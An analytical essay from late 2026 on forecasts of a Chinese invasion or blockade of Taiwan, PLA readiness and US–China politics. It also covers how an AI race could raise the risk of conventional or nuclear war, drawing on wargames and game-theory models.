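American officials think China is increasingly unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on four anonymous sources. The officials worry more about 2028 and beyond. Published forecasts fit this view fairly well, but people often quote them without saying whether they cover an invasion, a blockade or any kind of conflict.

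### What the forecasts cover

In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 10% chance that China would launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan "by 2028" (casens, 2022). That almost certainly means before 2028 begins, because the site had already marked the answer for "2025" as "No" with six weeks of that year left. On a separate question about a full-scale blockade, only 90 forecasters took part, and they gave a 40% chance of one before 2030 and 70% before 2035.

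Manifold's play-money market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May 2026. It resolves according to the Metaculus question, so the same definition of invasion should apply to both.

The defence intelligence company Janes looked at a shorter period. Its *Warning intelligence report* (July 2025) put the chance of a large-scale invasion in the next six to 12 months at 7%, up from 5% in December 2024, and the chance of continued intimidation without a military operation at 70%. No invasion came, but that is little evidence that 7% was the right estimate.

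| Event | Date of forecast | Period | Chance | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | November 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Full-scale invasion | May 2026 | Before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
| Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Large-scale invasion | July 2025 | Next 6 to 12 months | 7% | At least 7% |

The last column spreads the risk evenly over each period to make the forecasts comparable, but the risk is probably not even. If the chance of an invasion is 10% before 2028 and 32% before 2030, then the chance in 2028 and 2029, assuming none has happened by then, is about 24%. This is only a rough check, because different people made the two forecasts six months apart, but the result is consistent with the American officials' view of when the danger rises.

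The chances of a blockade and an invasion can't be added, because an invasion would very likely include a blockade. A missile attack on TSMC's factories alone would probably count as neither, so none of these forecasts covers the easiest way to stop Taiwan's chip production.

Surveys of specialists are scarce. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, cites a CSIS survey from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Only 10% of the leading experts surveyed thought an invasion "probable" this decade. This doesn't imply a 10% chance of war, since an expert who put the chance at 40% would presumably not have called it probable.

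Michael DeSombre, a senior American diplomat, said in October 2026 that investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict by 2027, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). He cited strong deterrence and described Xi as a "rational actor" who weighs strategic risks.

The evidence suggests that the chance of an invasion is a few percent in 2027 and perhaps 5 to 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. That is lower than Manifold's figure implies for those years, but traders have little reason to correct a price that is too high if doing so ties up their stake until 2030. A blockade or quarantine is more likely than an invasion.

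### What the 2027 goal means

American officials say that Xi told the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by force by 2027, the PLA's centenary. China has never publicly confirmed the order. Analysts generally read it as a goal for readiness rather than a date for an invasion, and American intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that China did not then plan to invade in 2027. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) calls the countdown to 2027 a mirage that causes needless panic.

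The goal still matters because Xi has not withdrawn it. If the PLA reached it two years late, he would have the option to invade in 2029.

The PLA does seem to be behind schedule. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has left only Xi and one other active member on the Central Military Commission, the seven-seat body that commands the armed forces. One official told Reuters that China still lacked many of the things it would need for an invasion, which would be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings. China has also reportedly concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion would have to succeed quickly, so the PLA would have to be better prepared before attempting one.

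Taiwan's defence ministry agrees about the PLA's limits. Its annual report on the Chinese threat says that China lacks the ability to mount an amphibious assault and that China's recent exercises have all centred on controlling the sea lanes to the island (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*, 2026). But the ministry thinks the purge of senior officers has made Beijing less predictable. The purge may have made the PLA less able to invade while also removing generals who might have warned Xi about this.

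Beijing also has a political reason to wait, since some Chinese officials hope that Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028 will bring in a friendlier government. The American officials expect the danger to grow if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions an identity separate from China's, wins a fourth term in a row.

Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, reports that the DPP won 10 of the 22 top local offices on 28 November, up from five in 2022, and concludes that its chances of winning the presidency in 2028 have improved. But local results are an imperfect guide, since the DPP did badly in 2022 and won the presidency 14 months later.

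### The drills of December 2025 and the surge of late 2026

On 29 and 30 December 2025 the PLA practised closing Taiwan's main ports and fired rockets into nearby waters. It called the exercise Justice Mission 2025.

China neither named nor announced its next big deployment. A senior Taiwanese security official said that in early November 2026 China had massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels across the region, a larger naval deployment than in Justice Mission 2025, and that they had simulated attacks on foreign forces and on cities, including Taiwan's. The official, quoted in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), compared China to a bank robber who points a gun through his coat pocket, which frightens the teller without setting off the alarm. By the official's account, Beijing wanted to pressure Taiwan and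 other governments before the month's international meetings while avoiding a diplomatic backlash. China said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises.

CSIS's *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang 2026) concludes instead that the activity of October and November was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since overlapping operations can still intimidate, and Beijing may have been happy to let them overlap. The disagreement mainly affects how to interpret the size of the fleet. The Taiwanese official took the presence of ships from three regional commands as a sign that China was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific. If Yang is right, the fleet's size is weaker evidence that China was preparing for any one campaign.

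Counts of activity close to Taiwan make the surge look less alarming. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, uses the Taiwanese defence ministry's figures:

| | November 2024 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military flights near Taiwan | 420 | 402 | 294 |

The busiest month of 2026 was November, and the busiest day was 2 November, with 49 aircraft. Yet the total was 27% lower than a year earlier. The ministry detected an average of fewer than eight Chinese navy ships a day and never more than 12, so most of the 100 or more vessels must have been farther away.

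The pressure also rose and fell with the political calendar. From 14 to 20 November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, flights averaged only four a day. On 28 November, when Taiwan voted, there were none. Beijing seems to have avoided embarrassing itself at its own summit or helping the DPP at the polls. This pattern looks more like political signalling than preparation for an imminent attack.

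### What Trump and Xi have said, and whether America would fight

Trump said in 2025 that Xi had promised not to invade Taiwan while Trump was in office. If Xi did promise this, the promise lasts until January 2029 and covers the year that worries American officials most. But Trump's account is the only evidence for the promise, and nothing would enforce it.

After Xi warned about Taiwan at the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump held back an arms package of about $14 billion for the island and called it a "negotiating chip". When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said only that Taiwan had come up and that Xi understood the American position. On 12 November, a week before the two met in Shenzhen, Xi urged peaceful reunification in a major speech on Taiwan and did not mention force.

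Trump treats arms for Taiwan as something to trade. This gives Xi a reason to keep talking, because he might get more by bargaining than by fighting, but it could also persuade him that the United States would not fight for the island.

Three of the people who spoke to Reuters thought Beijing might want to see the result of the 2028 presidential election, since American voters increasingly dislike military action abroad. But one official said Beijing sees both parties as largely agreed on Taiwan, which would make the result less useful to it.

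Willingness to fight also depends on having enough weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) says that the American arsenal is too depleted to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The war with Iran used up expensive air-defence missiles, although the Trump administration says that stocks remain adequate. The report's claim is hard to reconcile with DeSombre's confidence in deterrence. Each may exaggerate, because DeSombre had good reason to reassure investors and the report argues for buying more weapons. Low stocks would matter a great deal in a long war, since American forces quickly ran out of specialised anti-ship missiles in the CSIS wargames.

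For now, each side has weaknesses that make a war unattractive. That could change quickly if China repaired its command structure before the United States rebuilt its stocks.

### Signs of AI in China's military timing

There is no public sign that AI has affected when China might attack. The American officials who told Reuters why they expect no invasion before 2028 cited military readiness, corruption and elections, and did not mention AI or chips. The Taiwanese ministry's report, as Reuters describes it, discusses drones, ammunition and sea lanes.

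Forecasters also focus on factors other than AI. Janes lists developments that would make an invasion more likely, such as calls to remove Taiwan's government by force, larger bases and more frequent drills, and none of them involves technology. On the Metaculus page, the factors that users rated most important were China's new landing barges, Xi's re-election as Party leader and Taiwan's domestic politics.

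The PLA's choice of practice targets is slightly more revealing. In April 2025, it published footage of an attack on a mock-up of the natural gas terminal in Kaohsiung, the first time it had shown a specific piece of Taiwan's infrastructure as a target. A military thinking mainly about American AI might have chosen a chip factory. But destroying the gas terminals would cut power to the chip factories, so the choice does not rule out an interest in them.

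China's patrols towards Taiwan in November 2026 do not suggest a military response to the American rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on the 19th. China sent a joint air and sea patrol on the 21st, but it had also sent them on the 4th and 12th, and the one on the 12th involved more aircraft.

None of this shows what Xi discusses in private. American officials might not know, and might not tell a reporter if they did. The silence is also better evidence about an invasion, which needs months of visible preparation, than about a missile strike on a few factories. Even so, several groups that study China's timing closely have explained it without AI, as one would expect if Chinese leaders do not yet believe in a fast takeoff.

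### A war that comes before AGI

In AI scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a war over Taiwan is usually about AI. But China could also attack for political reasons before either government takes AGI seriously.

The further away a takeoff is, the more likely it is that a war unrelated to AI comes first. Some *AI 2027* forecasters later moved their best guess for superintelligence into the 2030s. Suppose the chance of a war unrelated to AI is 7% a year. The chance of such a war before a takeoff would then be about 7% if the takeoff were one year away, 25% if it were four years away and 44% if it were eight.

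The rapid progress of 2026 weakens the argument somewhat by making the longer estimates harder to defend. Governments could also start to take AGI seriously well before a takeoff. But the argument is sound for the next few years. If China attacked in 2028 after a DPP victory, AI would probably not be the main cause.

AI could still be a partial cause. If fear of an American lead in AI raised the yearly risk of war from 7% to 8%, and a war broke out, there would be a one-in-eight chance that it would not have happened that year without that fear. Historians might never know whether AI was a cause, because Beijing would justify any war as a matter of sovereignty.

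A war over Taiwan would change the course of AI, whatever caused it. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would very probably slow AI progress everywhere. The war might also make leaders who had ignored AGI pay attention to it, at an especially bad time. They could merge their countries' laboratories into secret military projects and treat the other side's data centres as targets. Safety researchers would struggle to get enough time and chips, and an agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach. However, if the attacks did enough damage, they might delay AGI by years.

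Even if China started a crisis over Taiwan for reasons other than AI, a settlement could improve its position in the AI race. To get the PLA to lift a blockade, Washington might relax its export controls or let Chinese companies use TSMC again, especially if the president saw chips as just another export.

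## How an AI race could lead to a wider or nuclear war

An AI race could also lead China and the United States into a war that did not begin with chip factories. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country in such a race could fall behind its rival, end up at war with it, or lose control of its own AI. They think AI could lead to war by threatening the nuclear weapons that each side relies on for its safety, making it harder to tell which side is stronger, or leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis.

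### Finding submarines and stopping warheads

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. As long as China and the United States both have this capability, neither can start a nuclear war without expecting to lose cities. They protect these weapons partly by hiding them on submarines or, in China's case, on trucks that move between sites. Some analysts worry that AI could find the submarines and trucks by combining data from many sensors, or could design a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. A country with such an AI could threaten nuclear war without fearing retaliation.

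In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence could give America a decisive advantage over China only if it overcame China's nuclear deterrent. Beijing would therefore reasonably see an American race for that advantage as a threat to its survival. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to favour nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, and Chinese strategists also think stability depends on both sides remaining vulnerable.

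Katzke and Futerman think America could pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, did not know about the project, or thought it had a good chance of winning the race. If China did not understand superintelligence, America would have much less reason to race. Keeping the project secret would be difficult because China could watch America's data centres, electricity use and researchers. And if the race were close enough for China to expect a good chance of winning, America would have no time to spare for safety. Better security would not remove the danger either, because if China could no longer keep up by stealing the models, it might see force as its only option.

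China might also act on a mistaken fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments worried about a first strike could be "quick on the trigger" in a crisis, even if AI could not actually disarm them. A government that expected to lose its missiles might fire them early, or let more officers launch them. Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues, in the Perry World House volume on AGI and international security, that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

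### Why nuclear deterrence would probably survive

James Fearon argues in the same volume that AI is unlikely to take away a well-prepared country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker would have to find and destroy every nuclear-armed submarine, truck and bomber at almost the same moment. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it realistically.

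Destroying all of a country's nuclear launchers in one attack would be very difficult. Suppose the country had 200 launchers, and the attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13%, and on average two would survive. Even if the chance for each launcher were 99.9%, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived, and one is enough to destroy a city.

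The defender could also make the attacker's task harder, often without advanced AI of its own, by building decoys, cutting its command systems off from other networks, and moving its launchers at random. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and China could put them in Qinghai Lake, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Even perfect missile defence would not fully protect the attacker, because a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. Delaney adds that an attacker would have to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened.

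Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that analysts cannot usefully discuss policy if they may credit AI with any ability that physics allows. Fearon has the stronger case for the first years after a takeoff. Even a brilliant plan would need many new sensors and interceptors, which would take time to build and test, and China could see some of this happening. It is much harder to say what might be possible later.

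If Fearon is right, the argument for a preventive attack on Taiwan is much weaker, because an American takeoff could not leave China helpless while China could still destroy American cities. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States but is still very dangerous to invade. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A government that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk if it cares enough about what is at stake.

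This protects China's own territory better than its claim to Taiwan. Fearon expects AI to improve conventional weapons and says it could help a country take or hold disputed territory. Chinese leaders might therefore feel safe from invasion but still fear that American AI would put Taiwan permanently out of reach. Fearon guesses that better targeting will, on balance, favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be badly exposed.

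The countermeasures are also dangerous. A country that hid bombs near its rival's ports would restore its deterrent, but it would also create new risks of accidents and theft, and the rival might start a war if it found the bombs.

### Power that nobody can count

Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no good way to measure AI strength. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger.

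Such a disagreement can cause a war even if power is not shifting. In the earlier example, everything in dispute was worth 1 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If each side put its own chance of winning at 0.65, each would expect to get 0.55 by fighting. No peaceful division could satisfy both, because together they would want at least 1.1.

Cyberattacks add to the confusion. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks. Fearon is more hopeful, because commanders who know that their systems might fail without warning have a good reason not to start a complicated operation. An amphibious invasion is among the most complicated military operations, so this caution could help Taiwan, but only if Chinese commanders suspect that their networks are compromised.

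Sarah Kreps argues for faster AI progress because she sees uncertainty as the main danger. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps fears a similar period before AGI arrives. AGI could then help, for example by simulating how a rival might interpret a blockade or new sanctions. If several governments ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were dangerous.

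Kreps assumes that governments can roughly judge their rivals' progress from published tests and the size of their data centres, but in a fast takeoff the leading laboratory would have strong reasons to hide its progress. Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which looks too long after the progress of 2026. Fearon gives a reason to distrust the simulations, which is that there are too few real cases of nuclear escalation to test them against, so leaders could not tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

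Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, objects that speed is itself dangerous because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps is probably right that prolonged secrecy is dangerous, but that is a better argument for openness than for speed.

### Faster decisions in a crisis

As armed forces use more AI, each side will have less time to respond to the other. Rendall and colleagues fear that some governments might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have promised not to, and Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But the Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A country that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack would have the most reason to build something similar with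 AI.

Human judgement has prevented at least one disaster of this kind. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A well-designed AI might have reached the same conclusion, but current systems can fail in ways their users do not expect, and an enemy might be able to trick them. Officers who rely on an AI might also accept a false warning without questioning it.

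AI advisers are not necessarily more warlike than people. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an exercise at George Mason University, an AI and a group of people each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The people refused to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, small Taiwanese-held island groups near the Chinese coast. But they sent escorts to help ships get through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. The AI was more cautious. The institute reports that China decided to invade after both approaches. Americans played the Chinese side, and AI has improved enormously since 2024, so this is weak evidence about how either Beijing or a current model would behave.

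### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether the two countries take these risks depends partly on whether they can avoid racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, sets out the problem in a short model. Each country chooses a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from disasters such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

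A country whose rival is accelerating should always accelerate too, because it will lose *c* either way. If its rival is careful, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x* but makes it lose *c*. Both countries will therefore race if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The left side of the condition is then 16.

| | Expected disaster cost of 10 | Expected disaster cost of 30 |
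|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 46 for the racer, 14 for the other |

If the expected cost is 10, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If the cost is 30, each country does best by copying its rival, so both can stay careful as long as each trusts the other to do so.

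Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They believe that even the winner would face a serious risk of war or of losing control of its AI. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could become powerful enough to overthrow the country's democracy. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. With the numbers in the right-hand column of the table above, that threshold rises to 53%. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but the one in the table requires much more trust, so inspections would have to be better too.

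The argument's main weakness is that leaders may not see the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the MAIM paper that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, Washington would go ahead if it saw a 10% chance of losing control of its AI but a 20% chance that China would build such an AI if America did not. It would change its mind only if it became much more confident that China was holding back.

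Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI could arrive in any round and each country keeps the same pace until then. In the left-hand example, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year, both countries can stay careful if this earns them at least 0.7 more in each year without AGI than racing alone would. With a 50% chance, the difference has to be at least 6. Restraint becomes harder to maintain as a takeoff gets closer, so an agreement would be easier to reach early.

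The model assumes that both countries have the same prospects and beliefs, but America is ahead, and Chinese leaders do not seem to expect a takeoff soon. The countries in the model also cannot attack each other. War appears only as part of *c*, although a losing country might prefer war to coming second.

### Nuclear wargames over Taiwan

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that people who say AI destabilises deterrence rely too heavily on existing literature. Wargames can at least show how people react when they have to make decisions, but the most detailed nuclear wargames about Taiwan were not designed to study AI.

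In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham added nuclear weapons to the earlier CSIS invasion game and ran it 15 times. The game was set in 2028, with teams playing China and the United States. The Chinese teams felt the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. Three of the 15 games ended in what Cancian and Heginbotham call "a nuclear holocaust".

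The Chinese teams mostly aimed their first nuclear strikes at military targets in Taiwan. Heginbotham said in California Insider's *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* that no American team simply gave up in response. When the Americans kept fighting with conventional weapons, China generally used more nuclear weapons. When the Americans struck Chinese cities with nuclear weapons, a general nuclear war followed. America's larger arsenal made no difference to how the Chinese teams thought about deterrence, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*.

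Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that diplomacy did far more than nuclear threats to stop Chinese teams from gambling on nuclear weapons. The United States could get a good outcome but not total victory, and it had to offer Beijing a way to stop fighting without humiliation.

Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their exercise took place in October 2025 at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. It was set in 2030 and introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan. The American side was at first reluctant to risk escalation, and lost the conventional war. Keay and Peters also concluded that America and China could keep a nuclear exchange limited, and that America had too few precision weapons and smaller nuclear weapons.

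The CSIS results deserve more weight because they come from 15 games, while Heritage's come from a single game designed to find gaps in American forces. But both found strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in a long war. Two older exercises by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, suggest that this pressure builds over time. According to CNAS (2023), both Chinese teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep America out, but neither felt a need to use a nuclear weapon early in the war. One of them did use a low-yield weapon.

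Three of the 15 games ended in nuclear catastrophe, but the players knew that nobody would die, so 20% is not an estimate of the risk in a real war. The players' motives are more useful evidence. If the teams playing China took nuclear risks because they thought defeat would bring down the Party, real leaders might do the same if they thought an American superintelligence would bring it down.

### Games about an AGI crisis

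RAND has run a separate series of exercises about AGI. In each two-hour exercise, according to RAND, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. Girven, writing for RAND, reports that the team ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

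One scenario was Two Moonshots, described earlier, in which China might reach AGI first. RAND ran another, Robot Insurgency, four times, and the main difficulty was working out who was responsible. The same problem could arise in a crisis over Taiwan. A president who did not know whether Beijing, a criminal group or a malfunctioning AI had caused an attack could easily retaliate against the wrong target. However, the players only advise an American president, so the exercises cannot show how China would respond to their advice.

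In *Red Kraken*, a CSIS game, cyberattacks by Chinese AI agents disrupt American ports just as Washington is deciding whether to send forces. The attacks do little permanent damage, but even a three-day delay could matter. American leaders would also have to work out whether Beijing was sending a warning, preparing for war or already attacking. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game of the AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

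### From a fight over chips to a nuclear crisis

A fight over Taiwan's chips would probably start well below the nuclear level. If Chinese leaders feared an American takeoff and destroyed TSMC's main factories with missiles, they would achieve their immediate aim within hours and could offer to stop. America could not get the factories back by fighting, so it might settle for sanctions. China would also not have a failing invasion to rescue, the situation that pushed the Chinese teams towards nuclear weapons in the CSIS games.

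But the takeoff might continue in American data centres. If Chinese leaders still expected it to leave them defenceless, they would have a reason to attack the data centres too, probably starting with cyberattacks. Washington might then mistake a limited attack on computers for the start of a much larger war.

The United States might also bomb missile launchers in mainland China to protect its ships and bases. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Beijing could not be sure whether America was trying to destroy its conventional or its nuclear forces. If Chinese leaders also believed that American AI could find the rest of their launchers, they might see each loss as a step towards a disarming strike. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but this situation would put its leaders under strong pressure to abandon it.

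In Fearon's auction model, the AI race makes a Taiwan crisis more dangerous by raising what both sides are willing to bid. China has long cared more about Taiwan than America has. If American leaders come to see the island's chips as vital, they may accept more nuclear risk to defend it, and both sides may fail to back down in time.

The best chance to stop the escalation would be before America attacked the mainland. American forces could fight only around Taiwan, though this would leave Chinese launchers on the mainland free to fire at them. Washington could also promise not to attack China's nuclear forces, and use the crisis channels agreed in September to explain what it was doing. China could help by keeping its nuclear missiles well away from its conventional ones. Stopping would be much less certain after a first nuclear strike, as the disagreement between CSIS and Heritage suggests.

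If the fighting stopped after an attack on only the factories, neither government would have to admit defeat. Beijing could say it had slowed American AI, and Washington could say Taiwan still governed itself.
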